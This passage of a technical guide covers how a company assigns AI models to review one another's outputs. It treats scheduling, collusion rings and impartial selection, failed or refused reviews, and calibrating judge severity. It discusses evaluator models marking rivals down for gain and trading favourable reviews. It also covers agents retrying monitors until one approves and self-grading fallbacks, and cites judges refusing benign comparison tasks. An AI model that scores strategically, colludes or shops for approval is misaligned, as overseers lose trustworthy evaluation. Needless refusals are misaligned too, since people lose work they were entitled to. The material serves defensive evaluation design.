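With many small reviews, this makes little difference. The company can let the linear program split reviews between evaluators, then give each of the few split reviews to a single evaluator. If it uses the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, the number of outputs with split reviews never exceeds the number of evaluators. In the six-model example, at most 6 of the 120 outputs have split reviews, and the company can assign those by hand if it has left some room under each cap.

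A simpler option is to convert the token cap into a number of reviews. An evaluator with a cap of 5 million tokens a day that uses an average of 25,000 per review can do 200 reviews a day. Because some reviews will run long, the company might plan for only 180. It should calculate the average separately for each pair of author and evaluator, since some authors may write much longer changes than others, and some evaluators write much longer critiques. If an evaluator's averages differ a lot between authors, a single number of reviews no longer represents its capacity, and the company should use the linear program with token caps instead.

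In a stream, nobody knows how long a review will be when it begins. The company can add the expected number of tokens to the evaluator's load when it assigns the review, then replace the estimate with the actual number when the review ends. Without the estimate, several long reviews could go to the same evaluator before any of them counted toward its load.

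## Random assignment, review cycles and evaluators with a stake in the result

The plans so far assume that an evaluator's scores have no effect on the evaluator. This assumption is reasonable when models check code and someone fixes the problems they find. It fails when a company uses the scores to rank the models, choose which ones to keep, or train them, because each evaluator then competes with the authors it scores.

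A ban on self-review doesn't remove this stake. Suppose A1, B1 and C score each other's work out of 10, and the company keeps the model with the highest average. Honest scores would put A1 first with 8.0 and B1 second with 7.8. If B1 scores A1's work two points too low, A1's average over its two evaluators drops to 7.0, and B1 wins. More evaluators reduce the effect. With eleven judges per model, as in *Agents-as-Peers*, the same two points would lower A1's average by only 0.18, and A1 would narrowly stay ahead.

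The US National Science Foundation ran a pilot in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals and got a bonus if their rankings agreed with the consensus. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, object that the bonus rewards guessing what other reviewers will say. But without it, applicants could improve their chances by marking rivals down. A company that rewarded AI evaluators for agreeing with the panel would face the same difficulty, and would probably also make their errors more correlated.

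The simplest remedy is to use evaluators that aren't among the models being compared. In a small pool, however, those models are often the best evaluators. The theory of peer review offers three other remedies.

### A ceiling on every pairing

Some conference reviewers try to get assigned a particular paper to help a friend or sink a rival. Jecmen and colleagues counter this by drawing the assignment at random, with a ceiling on the probability of each pairing. Let *s*(*i*, *j*) be how well evaluator *j* suits output *i*, *p*(*i*, *j*) the probability that *j* reviews *i*, and *q*(*i*, *j*) the ceiling. A linear program finds the probabilities that maximize the expected total match score, Σ *s*(*i*, *j*) *p*(*i*, *j*). The required number of reviews and the workload caps stay the same but now apply to sums of probabilities, and every pair must also satisfy 0 ≤ *p*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *q*(*i*, *j*).

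A ceiling of 0 works as an ordinary exclusion rule, and a ceiling of 1 imposes no restriction. Values in between suit pairings that are doubtful but not bad enough to ban. A company might set a ceiling of 0.1 for two models that share a developer but not a series.

The company still has to turn the program's probabilities into an assignment. Drawing each pairing separately could overload some evaluators and leave some outputs with too few. Jecmen and colleagues instead adjust the probabilities around a loop. Suppose X and Y must review one output each. X has a 70% chance of getting output 1 and a 30% chance of getting output 2, and Y has the reverse. Raising X's probability for output 1 means raising Y's for output 2 and lowering the other two probabilities, all by the same amount. The method either raises X's probability for output 1 by 0.3, which gives X output 1, or lowers it by 0.7, which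 gives X output 2. It chooses the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, which keeps X's overall chance of getting output 1 at 70%. In a larger problem, each step makes at least one more probability or total a whole number, and the method repeats until every pairing is certain or ruled out.

Jecmen and colleagues tested this on data from the 2018 ICLR conference, which had 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. A 50% ceiling kept 90.8% of the highest possible match score. The score did not fall further when they also divided the reviewers into random groups of 15 and barred reviewers in the same group from being assigned to the same paper.

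A small pool has less room for randomness. In the six-model example, each of A1's outputs needs two reviews and has four permitted evaluators, so their assignment probabilities average 50% and the ceiling can't be lower. A 50% ceiling works without exceeding any workload cap. The fixed plan sent all of A1's outputs to B2 and D1, and all of A2's to B1 and C1. If B2 scores everything two points too low, that plan lowers A1's average score by one point and leaves A2's unchanged. The random plan lowers both averages by half a point, so the comparison stays fair.

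B2 still gains on both of them, because a ceiling limits how much one evaluator can affect one author but not the benefit of marking rivals down. The method's original purpose is also less relevant here, because models don't normally choose what they review. It would matter more if a company assigned outputs according to each model's self-reported strengths.

### Banning review cycles

Random assignment may still give two reviewers each other's papers, which lets them trade favourable reviews. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) studies assignments that rule this out. In a *review cycle* of length two, A and B review each other's work. In a cycle of length three, A reviews B's work, B reviews C's and C reviews A's.

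Short cycles are common unless someone prevents them. Boehmer and colleagues built test conferences from ICLR papers, with the papers' authors as reviewers. Each paper needed three reviews, and each reviewer could do up to six. In the assignments with the highest match score, at least 20% of reviewers and papers were in a two-way cycle. Banning these cycles lowered the score by at most 0.8% on average.

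That figure comes from an integer program with a separate constraint for every possible cycle, which requires at least one pairing in the cycle to stay unused. For three-way cycles, the program ran out of memory on conferences with more than 225 papers. A faster method repeatedly adds the best remaining pairing that doesn't complete a cycle. If no such pairing is left for a paper that still needs a reviewer, the method moves a reviewer over from another paper and gives that other paper to someone who can take one more. This method lowered the score by about 3%, whether the ban covered cycles of two or cycles of up to four.

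Finding an assignment without two-way cycles is NP-hard even if each paper needs only one review and no reviewer is qualified for more than three papers. The case closest to a pool of models treats all of a model's outputs as one paper and assumes that if A may review B, B may review A. In that case, an efficient method can find an assignment without two-way cycles, provided that every model gives as many reviews as it receives. Banning three-way cycles as well makes the problem NP-hard again, even with two reviews each. These results matter little for a pool of only six models.

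In a small pool, an assignment without short cycles may not exist. Boehmer and colleagues prove that their faster method always finds one if there are enough papers, but even with one paper per author and no conflicts of interest, their formula for avoiding two-way cycles requires nearly 90 papers.

The six-model plan arranges the models in a circle, and each model reviews the next two. Each review therefore moves one or two places around the circle, and a cycle has to move six places to return to its starting model. Two reviews move at most four places, so no two models review each other. Three reviews move six places if each moves two, which creates two three-way cycles: A1 reviews C1, C1 reviews B2 and B2 reviews A1, while B1 reviews A2, A2 reviews D1 and D1 reviews B1.

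Rearranging the plan can't remove all the short cycles. Every model in the example reviews at least two others, and at least two others review it. Suppose there are no two-way or three-way cycles, and take two models that A1 reviews. Neither can review A1, because that would create a two-way cycle, and neither can review A1's two reviewers, because that would create a three-way cycle. Each therefore has only two models left to review, the other one of the pair and the one remaining model, and must review both. The two models then review each other, which contradicts the assumption that there are no two-way cycles.

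Reciprocal review is harder to avoid if the developer, rather than the individual model, has the stake in the result. In the six-model example, the workload caps force the A and B models to review each other's outputs. Doubling the caps of C1 and D1 would end that exchange but create others, because C1 and D1 would review everything by A and B and still need at least one A or B model to review each of their own outputs. Four families are too few to prevent this. If each family needs reviews from two others, there must be eight reviewing relationships among only six pairs of families, so at least two pairs must review each other. Avoiding this requires at least five families, or 2*k* + 1 if each family needs reviews from *k* others.

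A ban on cycles is probably less useful for models than for people. Evaluators can trade favours only if they recognise each other's work or know how the other scored theirs. Removing names and starting each review in a new session takes away most of that information. A small penalty on two-way cycles, which AAAI used in 2021, has little downside and is enough where the pool allows it.

### Groups that judge only each other

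*Impartial selection* uses a rule for choosing winners under which no participant can change its own chance of winning through what it reports about the others. This removes the incentive to misreport in order to win.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) considers a contest in which participants nominate each other for a single prize. The simplest impartial rule splits them at random into voters and candidates, then gives the prize to the candidate with the most nominations from the voters. Since only voters' nominations count and voters can't win, nobody can improve their own chances by nominating dishonestly.

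The rule is less accurate because the participant with the most nominations becomes a voter half the time, and when it is a candidate, only half its nominations count on average. The rule therefore guarantees only that the winner will have, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as that participant. Splitting the participants into *k* groups and considering them in turn raises the guarantee to (*k* − 1)/2*k*, which is a third for three groups and approaches a half as *k* grows.

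No impartial rule can guarantee more than a half, as a case with two participants shows. If they nominate each other, one of them wins with a probability of at most 1/2. If that participant withdraws its nomination of the other, its own chance of winning can't change under an impartial rule. The rule therefore still picks it at most half the time, even though it is now the only participant with a nomination. Such worst cases involve very few nominations. If the leader has four nominations, even the two-group rule guarantees 41%.

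A company that wants to keep several models can't run a one-winner rule repeatedly, because each choice changes the remaining models' chances and restores the incentive. The standard alternative, called *Partition*, divides the participants into groups and gives each group a fixed number of places. Only scores from outside a group decide who fills its places. This works badly if the best participants fall into one group. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 18 participants in three groups and six places. Everyone agrees that four of the best six are in the first group and two in the second, but Partition takes two from each group.

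Aziz and colleagues propose *Exact Dollar Partition*, which lets the scores decide how many places each group gets:

1. Each evaluator divides one point among the models it reviewed, all of them from other groups.
2. Each group gets a share of the places equal to its share of all the points.
3. If a share isn't a whole number, the method rounds it up or down at random, so that the group's average number of places is exactly its share.
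4. The models with the highest scores from outside the group fill its places.

An evaluator gives away exactly one point, always to other groups, so its scores can't change its own group's share. They can't change its position within the group either, because only outsiders' scores count there. The rounding has to be random, because Aziz and colleagues prove that no fixed rounding rule can both fill the exact number of places and stay impartial.

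The six-model plan already fits this method. The A models form one group, the B models form another, and C1 and D1 can form the third because they don't review each other. Grouping by family also stops related models from helping one another, because even a whole group acting together can't gain more places for itself.

Suppose the company wants to keep three models. The B models, C1 and D1 each give three-quarters of their point to the A model they reviewed, while A1 and A2 divide theirs equally between the other groups. The A models receive 3 of the 6 points, so they get 1.5 of the three places, and each of the other groups gets 0.75. If A1 and A2 are the best two models, Exact Dollar Partition keeps both half the time, while Partition always drops one of them because it gives each group one place.

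The loss is much smaller in a large pool. Aziz and colleagues simulated a contest like the National Science Foundation's, with 130 proposals, four groups and 30 places. Compared with taking the highest scores, Exact Dollar Partition chose about one more proposal from outside the top 30 on average, and Partition chose about two more. The simulated reviewers made random errors but never marked a rival down on purpose, so the comparison shows the loss of accuracy from impartiality but not the benefit of discouraging such manipulation. Exact Dollar Partition can also do worse than Partition if one outstanding participant shares a group with weak ones, because the points the outstanding participant earns may win places for the weak ones.

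Both methods choose a set of winners without ranking every candidate, so they are more useful to a company deciding which models to keep than to one publishing a leaderboard.

### Bias or strategy?

These remedies assume that participants adjust the scores they give in order to win. A language model may instead score its rivals too low because it is biased toward its own style or misjudges the question.

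*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies voting methods to models that evaluate one another. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models from 2024 answered the same questions, and each ranked all six unnamed answers, including its own. On a general set of questions, every model ranked itself 0.11 to 0.90 places higher than the other five ranked it. But on a maths set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself 0.67 places lower than its peers did, and one version of GPT-4o ranked itself 0.15 places lower. Ranking itself lower would not help a model win, so bias or poor judgement is a more natural explanation than an attempt to win.

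But the study can't settle the question, because Gao and colleagues treat each model's preferences as fixed and leave incentives to later work.

Their results show that the way a company combines rankings can limit the damage from either cause. They used the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order that conflicts least with the evaluators' preferences between pairs of models. On the three question sets that GPT-4 wrote for the study, including the models' rankings of themselves moved no model's average position by more than about 0.3 places. The method makes one distorted ranking less influential, but it doesn't make the result impartial, since an evaluator's ranking can still affect its own position.

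An incentive can influence a model's scores only if something connects the two. A model with fixed weights that scores unnamed outputs in a new session, with no mention of a contest, has no information about what its scores will lead to. A prompt could supply the connection, for example by saying that the company will retire the lowest-ranked model. Training could also supply it if the company rewards models for their position in the ranking and the training adjusts how they score as well as how they answer. Giving rivals low scores would then earn a higher reward, and training could strengthen the habit even if no model ever reasoned about winning. The case for impartial methods is strongest under this kind of training. If the company only ranks finished models, it can keep the contest out of the prompt and avoid the loss of accuracy that impartial methods cause.

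A company can test for strategic scoring by having an evaluator score the same outputs twice, changing only whether the prompt says that the scores will affect the evaluator's own ranking. An evaluator's bias toward its own style should appear in both sets of scores. If it gives rivals lower scores only when its ranking is at stake, especially rivals ranked close to it, it is responding to the incentive.

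## Reassigning reviews when an evaluator fails

A valid assignment can fail once reviews begin. An evaluator may go offline, decline to judge some outputs, or keep returning judgments that carry little information. Whoever runs the reviews then has to notice the failure, decide how to count the missing review, and find a replacement that the exclusion rules allow.

### How reviews fail

The simplest failure is that the evaluator returns no answer, because the request times out, the provider limits how many requests it accepts per minute, or the account runs out of money. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges give the same verdict when someone rewords the question. On one task, the researchers' credit ran out after Claude Sonnet had completed 44 of 260 comparisons and Claude Opus 170. Both runs fell below the study's minimum sample, so the paper reports no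 result for either. An evaluator can also skip items within a batch, which is harder to notice. In another part of the study, a batch of fifty items came back eight short, and the researchers rejected it and sent it again because every label after a gap would have been attached to the wrong item.

An evaluator can also return a refusal or text with no readable verdict. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found previously unnoticed refusals in eight of their project's earlier reports. Their judge, a Claude model, declined to score two of six safety questions regardless of the answer. The provider sends such refusals as normal responses, not errors, so the software averaged the other four scores.

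Evaluators sometimes refuse material that isn't obviously dangerous. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of requests to pick the more relevant of two passages from a COVID-19 research collection, and gave malformed answers to another 22.4%. It declined no requests on the other three tasks. Claude Opus declined 5.1% of the same passage-comparison requests, and the other 23 judges declined none. A company should therefore track failures separately for each evaluator and each type of work.

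The hardest failures to notice are verdicts that look fine but carry little information. When Awuni and colleagues tried Falcon 40B as a judge, it called a tie 88.5% of the time, compared with an average of 3.4% for the judges they kept. Counting ties wouldn't have caught the problem with Gemma, because it usually named a winner. But when the two answers swapped places, it named a different winner in 78.8% of cases. A judge that picked at random would reverse itself half the time, so a rate well above half means the judge is following the order of the answers rather than their content.

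An empty list of flaws may mean that the output is clean or that the critic failed. Song had three models look for security problems in two code libraries, using three sets of instructions. One model reported nothing in the smaller library under two of the three sets, though it worked normally otherwise. Song did not determine whether the code was clean, the model had missed the flaws, or its output had failed. A company can reduce this ambiguity by making critics list what they checked and by occasionally slipping in an output with a known bug.

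Judges may also need an option to abstain. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, let them answer "N/A" instead of giving a score. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so on nearly half of one type of altered input. Allowing abstentions leaves more reviews missing, but the scores they replace would have meant little.

### A missing review is not a pass

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are harmful, and the evaluator refuses to score half of the harmful ones. It scores 90 outputs and finds 10 harmful, so the measured rate is about 11% instead of 20%. Counting the refusals as harmless lowers the measured rate further, to 10%.

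More generally, let *h* be the true share of harmful outputs, and let *a*<sub>h</sub> and *a*<sub>s</sub> be the shares of harmful and safe outputs that the evaluator scores. If its scores are correct, the harmful share among scored outputs will be

*h a*<sub>h</sub> / (*h a*<sub>h</sub> + (1 − *h*) *a*<sub>s</sub>).

If *a*<sub>h</sub> and *a*<sub>s</sub> are equal, they cancel and the result is *h*. An outage that affects outputs at random therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Refusals are more dangerous because evaluators tend to refuse to review the outputs that matter most.

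An evaluator's refusals can distort a comparison between authors. If two authors each write 20 harmful outputs in 100, and the evaluator refuses to review half of the first author's harmful outputs but none of the second's, the first author looks nearly twice as safe when the refused outputs are dropped.

The company can at least work out how wrong its figure could be. In the example, the ten unscored outputs might all be safe or all be harmful, so the true rate is between 10% and 20%. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's yes-or-no judgments, did the same with 5,965 unreadable answers, 7.09% of the total. It filled the gaps first in the way that would most strengthen its main result, then in the way that would most weaken it. The effect had the same direction both times, but its size remained uncertain. A better remedy, if the company can afford it, is to have a person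 check a random sample of the missing cases. If that person checks five of the ten refused outputs and finds all five harmful, the best estimate goes back up to 20%.

### What researchers did with failed reviews

Fourteen sessions in Song's experiment failed, five from timeouts or crashes and nine from unreadable outputs. Song first scored them as reviews that had found nothing, then excluded them because a failed call isn't a review. Eight of the 14 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the version of the task that withheld the original request. Its F1 score in that version was 24.6% with the failures counted as zero and 27.0% with them excluded.

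Both figures are useful. The higher one measures how well Flash reviews when it responds. The lower one is the higher figure multiplied by 82/90, the fraction of sessions that worked, so it is closer to what a company gets for each review it orders. The choice between them affected one of Song's findings, because withholding the request seemed to raise Flash's score by 3.0 points when failures were excluded but by only 0.9 when they were counted as zero.

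Kohli replaced 28 unreadable judgments, under 0.1% of the total, with pseudorandom labels from a fixed formula. This kept nine votes on every item, and the replacements were too rare to matter. At higher failure rates, they would make a judge look less accurate than it is. On a task with three labels, a judge that is right in 70% of its answers but fails to answer 20% of the time would appear to be right only 62.7% of the time. Its random errors would also be unrelated to the other judges' errors, so the panel would look more independent than it was. A live monitor should never use this method, since some of the random labels would let dangerous actions through.

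Most studies drop the failures, which is easiest to defend when failures are rare and evenly spread across whatever the study compares. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checks both conditions. Fewer than 3% of each judge's answers lacked a valid score, and each kind of failure was about as common on the original texts as on the altered ones. Failures were less even in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), where the smallest of seven models produced unreadable output in 23% of ratings. The paper calculates each model's error rate three ways, counting failures as positive, counting them as negative, and leaving them out. The choice changed the rate by less than 2 percentage points for five models and by at most 6.1 points for any of the seven. Any company can run this test on its own results in a few minutes.

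Awuni and colleagues removed Falcon from the main analysis, using criteria they had set before calculating any family preference. Someone who sets the criteria afterwards can use them to drop a judge whose verdicts are unwelcome. They applied a similar standard to their three human annotators and left out one who gave nearly the same confidence every time, wrote no notes and rarely agreed with the other two.

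Evaluation software has default ways of handling failed reviews. The tool described in Microsoft's *Grader* gives an output a score of 0 if every attempt to grade it fails, and records the error alongside the score. This penalizes the author for the evaluator's failure, whereas counting a failed review as clean would favor the author. An author that passes 90% of its checks would appear to pass 81% if the grader failed on a random tenth of its outputs. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* describes a better default for its security-testing tool, which records unreadable outputs as errors, separate from both passes and fails.

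### Steps for reassigning a review

A company needs a fixed procedure, so that nobody improvises during an outage:

1. **Detect the failure.** Check every response for a refusal and a readable verdict, and count the items in every batch. Over longer periods, check each judge's rate of ties and reversals. If the check itself can't read the response, treat the review as failed. Bellibatlu and colleagues apply the same principle to the automatic checks on their dataset.
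2. **Retry a fixed number of times.** Microsoft's tool makes up to two more attempts, with increasing waits and a ten-minute limit. Waiting helps with timeouts and rate limits. For unreadable answers, a clearer prompt may work better, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) rewrote its judge's prompt for this reason. A consistent refusal calls for a different evaluator.
3. **Record the review as missing.** Note the author, the evaluator, the reason and the number of attempts.
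4. **Recompute the assignment for unfinished reviews only.** Keep every completed review.
5. **Check every fallback against the exclusion rules.** Do this for each call, using the name of the model that will answer.
6. **Pass what remains to a person.** This includes any output that no permitted evaluator can take before the deadline.

Retries should stop at the first usable verdict, whatever it is. If a monitor wrongly approves a dangerous action 10% of the time and its answers are independent, an agent that can ask three times will get at least one approval about 27% of the time.

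As with early stopping, an output needs no replacement review if the missing vote could no longer change the verdict.

For the other outputs, the company can reuse its flow network. It lowers each evaluator's cap by the number of reviews that evaluator has finished, and each output's requirement by the number of finished reviews that output has received. It then removes the links between each output and any family that has already reviewed it.

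In the six-model plan, for example, D1 reviews A1's and B1's outputs. Suppose it finishes A1's and then goes offline, leaving B1's 20 outputs without their second review. A1 is the other reviewer of those outputs, so the replacement can't come from family A or B, and only C1 qualifies. That would raise C1's load from 40 reviews to 60.

If the company caps every model at 48 reviews, C1 can take only eight of the 20. A2 could take the other 12, though those outputs would then have two reviewers from one family. But A2 already has 40 reviews, so 12 more would put it four over the cap. To keep A2 within the cap, A1 can take over four of A2's reviews of D1's outputs, if A2 hasn't started them. C1 and A2 then have 48 reviews each and A1 has 44. Handing D1's work to the next model on a list would not produce this assignment.

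### When the fallback turns out to be the author

A default setting can override exclusion rules that a company applied carefully when it made the plan. The most direct example is Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the software uses the grading model that the user names or, if the user names none, the model assigned to the grader role. If there is neither, the model under evaluation grades its own outputs. This causes no error, and the scores look normal. The user can prevent it by marking the grader role as required, which makes the software stop with an error instead.

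A fixed default can cause the same problem. Promptfoo's grader is GPT-5 unless the user changes it, so a company that tests an application built on GPT-5 would have the model grade its own outputs. A company that sends every failed request to one general-purpose backup could also run into this, since the backup may have written some of the outputs.

Many services also let users request a model by a short alias, and the service can change which version the alias refers to. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that an agent tool's aliases for Claude Sonnet and Opus referred to later versions than the ones they were testing. If one of those later versions had written the outputs, a rule that compared only the requested names would have allowed it to review them. The company should store the version that actually answered, where the provider reports it, and compare it with the version that wrote the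 output.

Even the same model may not be an equivalent replacement when it is reached by another route. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to rate the same summaries twice on a five-point scale, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time through the provider's direct interface but only 68.4% through the agent tool. On true-or-false questions, consistency fell less, from 100% to 91.0%. A company should test a backup route on its own work before it needs that route.

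### Losing D1 from the six-model pool

Suppose D1 is unavailable as a reviewer from the start. Its 20 outputs still need reviews, so the total remains 240. Each of the 80 outputs from the A and B models still needs a review from C1 or D1, so C1 must review all 80, which is twice its cap. The A and B models stay at 40 reviews each.

Raising every model's cap to 48 restores the total capacity to exactly 240, but C1 can then cover only 48 of those 80 outputs. The other 32 get both reviews from one family. In an even split, B1 and B2 both review 16 of the A models' outputs, and A1 and A2 both review 16 of the B models' outputs. The company has four options:

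| Option | C1's reviews | Reviews by each A or B model | Outputs with two reviewer families | Remaining outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload C1 | 80 | 40 | 120 | None |
| Weaken independence (caps of 48) | 48 | 48 | 88 | 32 with both reviews from one family |
| Delay (caps of 40) | 40 | 40 | 80 at first | 40 waiting for a second review |
| Accept fewer reviews (caps of 40) | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 with only one review |

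Delay is usually the best choice for scoring if D1 will be back soon and nobody needs the results before then. But the original plan had no spare capacity, so the backlog won't clear by itself. If the models write the same number of outputs every day, the backlog grows by 40 reviews for each day D1 is out. After a one-day outage, raising C1's and D1's caps to 44 would clear it in five days.

Under a deadline, the choice depends on why C1 has a cap. If the cap is only a budget, paying for 40 extra reviews keeps every rule intact. If the cap is the provider's rate limit, the extra requests will time out and create more missing reviews.

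If C1 can't take the extra work, two reviewers from one family are probably much better than one reviewer. At the error correlations that Kohli measured, two judges from one family are worth 1.39 independent votes, and two from different families are worth 1.44. These figures come from labelling pairs of sentences, and the gap may be wider for code. Using two reviewers from one family also compromises independence less than letting A2 review A1's outputs, because neither reviewer is related to the author.

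Accepting fewer reviews makes sense when mistakes do little harm. The company should choose the 40 outputs at random, in equal numbers from each of the A and B models, so that the shortage doesn't fall on one model's outputs.

Live monitoring changes the order of preference. Delay is more disruptive than in a batch, because the agent stops work while it waits. It is still the right choice for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, and if no monitor answers within a set time, a person should decide. Overloading C1 is also riskier, since a long queue holds up every agent that depends on it. The company must also make sure that a timeout never counts as approval.

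For most other actions, accepting weaker independence is the better compromise. The company can use a second monitor from the same family as the first or, if nothing else is available, one from the agent's own family, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Dropping from two monitors to one is reasonable only for actions that are easy to reverse, because it lets more bad actions through.

The company can find weak points in advance by removing each evaluator from the flow network in turn. If A1 failed, the reviews could be reassigned so that no remaining model does more than 54 and every output still has reviewers from two families. Losing D1 would be harder to absorb. Models from one developer may also fail together. If an outage disabled both A models, C1 and D1 would each have to do 80 reviews. A standby evaluator from a fifth family would help in all three cases, while a third A model would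 help only if A1 failed alone.

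## Keeping scores comparable when evaluators differ or are retired

A replacement evaluator can supply a missing review, but its score may not be comparable to the one it replaces. If C1 gives one change 7 out of 10 and A2 gives another change 8, the second change may be better, or A2 may just give higher scores. Likewise, when a developer retires a judge and the company switches to its successor, average scores may drop even though the authors' work is as good as before.

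### Separating severity from quality

An evaluator's *severity* is how strictly it scores on average, compared with others on the same outputs. The simplest way to separate severity from quality is an additive model:

*S*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> + *l*<sub>j</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>.

Here *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the score that evaluator *j* gives output *i*, *q*<sub>i</sub> is the output's quality, and *l*<sub>j</sub> is the evaluator's leniency. The error *e*<sub>ij</sub> covers everything else, including random noise and any bias evaluator *j* has against output *i* in particular. Each version of a judge counts as a separate evaluator.

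If two evaluators score the same output, subtracting one score from the other removes the quality:

*S*<sub>i1</sub> − *S*<sub>i2</sub> = (*l*<sub>1</sub> − *l*<sub>2</sub>) + (*e*<sub>i1</sub> − *e*<sub>i2</sub>).

Averaging the differences between two judges' scores over many shared outputs shrinks the errors and leaves the difference in leniency. Without shared outputs, that difference can't be separated from a difference in the quality of the work. Suppose judge 1 scores only author A's work and averages 8, while judge 2 scores only author B's work and averages 7. A may be one point better, or A and B may be equally good and judge 1 one point more lenient. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, and more scores of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

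Two evaluators can be linked through others. In the six-model plan, B2 and D1 both review A1's outputs, D1 and A1 both review B1's, and A1 and B1 both review C1's. Together with the plan's other pairings, these connect all six evaluators, so the company can estimate every difference in leniency from its ordinary reviews. If each output received only one review, no evaluators would be linked.

Exclusion rules can also remove the shared outputs that link evaluators' scores. If a pool has only two families and each reviews only the other's work, no output gets a score from both. The company then needs some outputs from a third source, such as a person or an unrelated model, for both to score. The engineering-diagram benchmark described earlier has this kind of link, because GPT and Claude both score the outputs of Gemma and Qwen.

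Exam boards have long dealt with the same problem in human markers. Their usual tool, the many-facet Rasch model, is an additive model for scores that come in steps:

ln(*P*<sub>k</sub> / *P*<sub>k−1</sub>) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − *t*<sub>k</sub>,

where *P*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of a score of *k* and *t*<sub>k</sub> is how hard it is to get from *k* − 1 to *k*. It allows for the fact that a step from 9 to 10 may be harder than one from 5 to 6.

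### A worked example with 50 anchors

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of outputs that several evaluators, or versions of one evaluator, score so that their scores can be compared. If the old judge's scores on 50 anchors average 7.2 and the new judge's average 6.6, the new judge is stricter by 0.6. If the 50 differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of this offset is 1.0/√50, or 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

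The old judge gave author A an average of 7.5, and the new judge gives author B an average of 7.1. Adding the offset of 0.6 puts B at 7.7 on the old scale, which reverses the order. But B's lead of 0.2 is not much larger than the offset's standard error of 0.14, so the company can't yet tell which author is better. Halving that error would take 200 anchors.

Having both judges score the same outputs matters because differences in quality between separate samples would add to the error. If each judge had scored a different random sample of 50, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores would be √(1.5²/50 + 1.5²/50), or 0.30.

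The correction works much better for averages than for single outputs. After adding 0.6, the new judge's score for a single output still typically differs from the old judge's by about a point. To find out why, the company can have each judge score the anchors twice. If each judge's two scores for an anchor differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, random noise explains only a quarter of the variance in the differences between the judges' scores. The rest is real disagreement about particular outputs, which an offset can't remove.

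The company has to collect the old judge's scores before retirement because requests to a retired model fail. If it has stored old outputs with their scores, the new judge can score those outputs at any time, but they come only from older author models. After retirement, the company can't use the old judge to score newer models' outputs, repeat scores to measure the judge's noise, or fill gaps in the records. If it relies on stored scores, it must assume that the offset between the two judges' scores stays the same for work better than any the old judge scored.

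### How much judges differ

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models each mark 977 Portuguese student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their averages were up to 219 points apart. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below it. Correlation can't reveal this gap because it stays the same when a judge takes 100 points off every essay.

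Trained human markers differ far less in strictness than models do. On four sets of English essays, the two human markers' average marks were about 1% of the scale apart, while the strictest and most lenient of the 11 models were 15% to 33% apart. The extremes of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two judges are, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times the humans'.

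New versions also changed the marks substantially:

| Replacement | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Two successive Sonnet updates shifted scores in opposite directions, so a company can't assume that newer judges are stricter. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' writing scores would have dropped sharply even if the writing was no worse.

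To notice such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. In one of these checks, all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had withdrawn it between the Portuguese and English rounds. Its Portuguese marks were already complete, but the study has no English marks from it. Repeating the essays would have been more useful if the judge had kept responding but marked differently, since a judge that stops responding is easy to notice.

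Sunkavalli then tested how well anchors correct the differences, in an analysis added after registering the study's plan. Without correction, the judges' marks had a typical error of 191 points against the human marks. Subtracting an offset estimated from 10 anchor essays lowered this to 167, and using 100 essays lowered it to 160. Rescaling the judge's marks to fit the human scale as well lowered it to 154. The first few anchors gave most of the improvement, but most of the error remained.

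Differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in the marks, and disagreements over particular essays for 14.3%. An offset removes only the variation from severity. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed according to the human scores but failed under Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. An offset from 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of all essays still got the wrong result.

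A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harder on strong essays, relative to human markers, than on weak ones. On another set, the pattern was reversed. An offset is also specific to the prompt used to measure it. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the judges kept nearly the same order from strictest to most lenient in Portuguese, but not in English.

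### When the new judge uses different criteria

Suppose the old judge gives a thorough but long answer 8 and a short one 6, while its replacement scores short answers more favorably and gives them 6 and 7. The average falls from 7 to 6.5. Adding 0.5 to each new score restores the average, but the short answer still ranks first. Stretching the scale wouldn't fix this either, because any conversion that keeps higher scores higher also keeps the replacement's ranking.

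Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish this change of order from a simple change of average and from a loss of resolution, in which the judge gives nearly everything the same score. They tested three replacements of open-weight judges on a pool of research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions:

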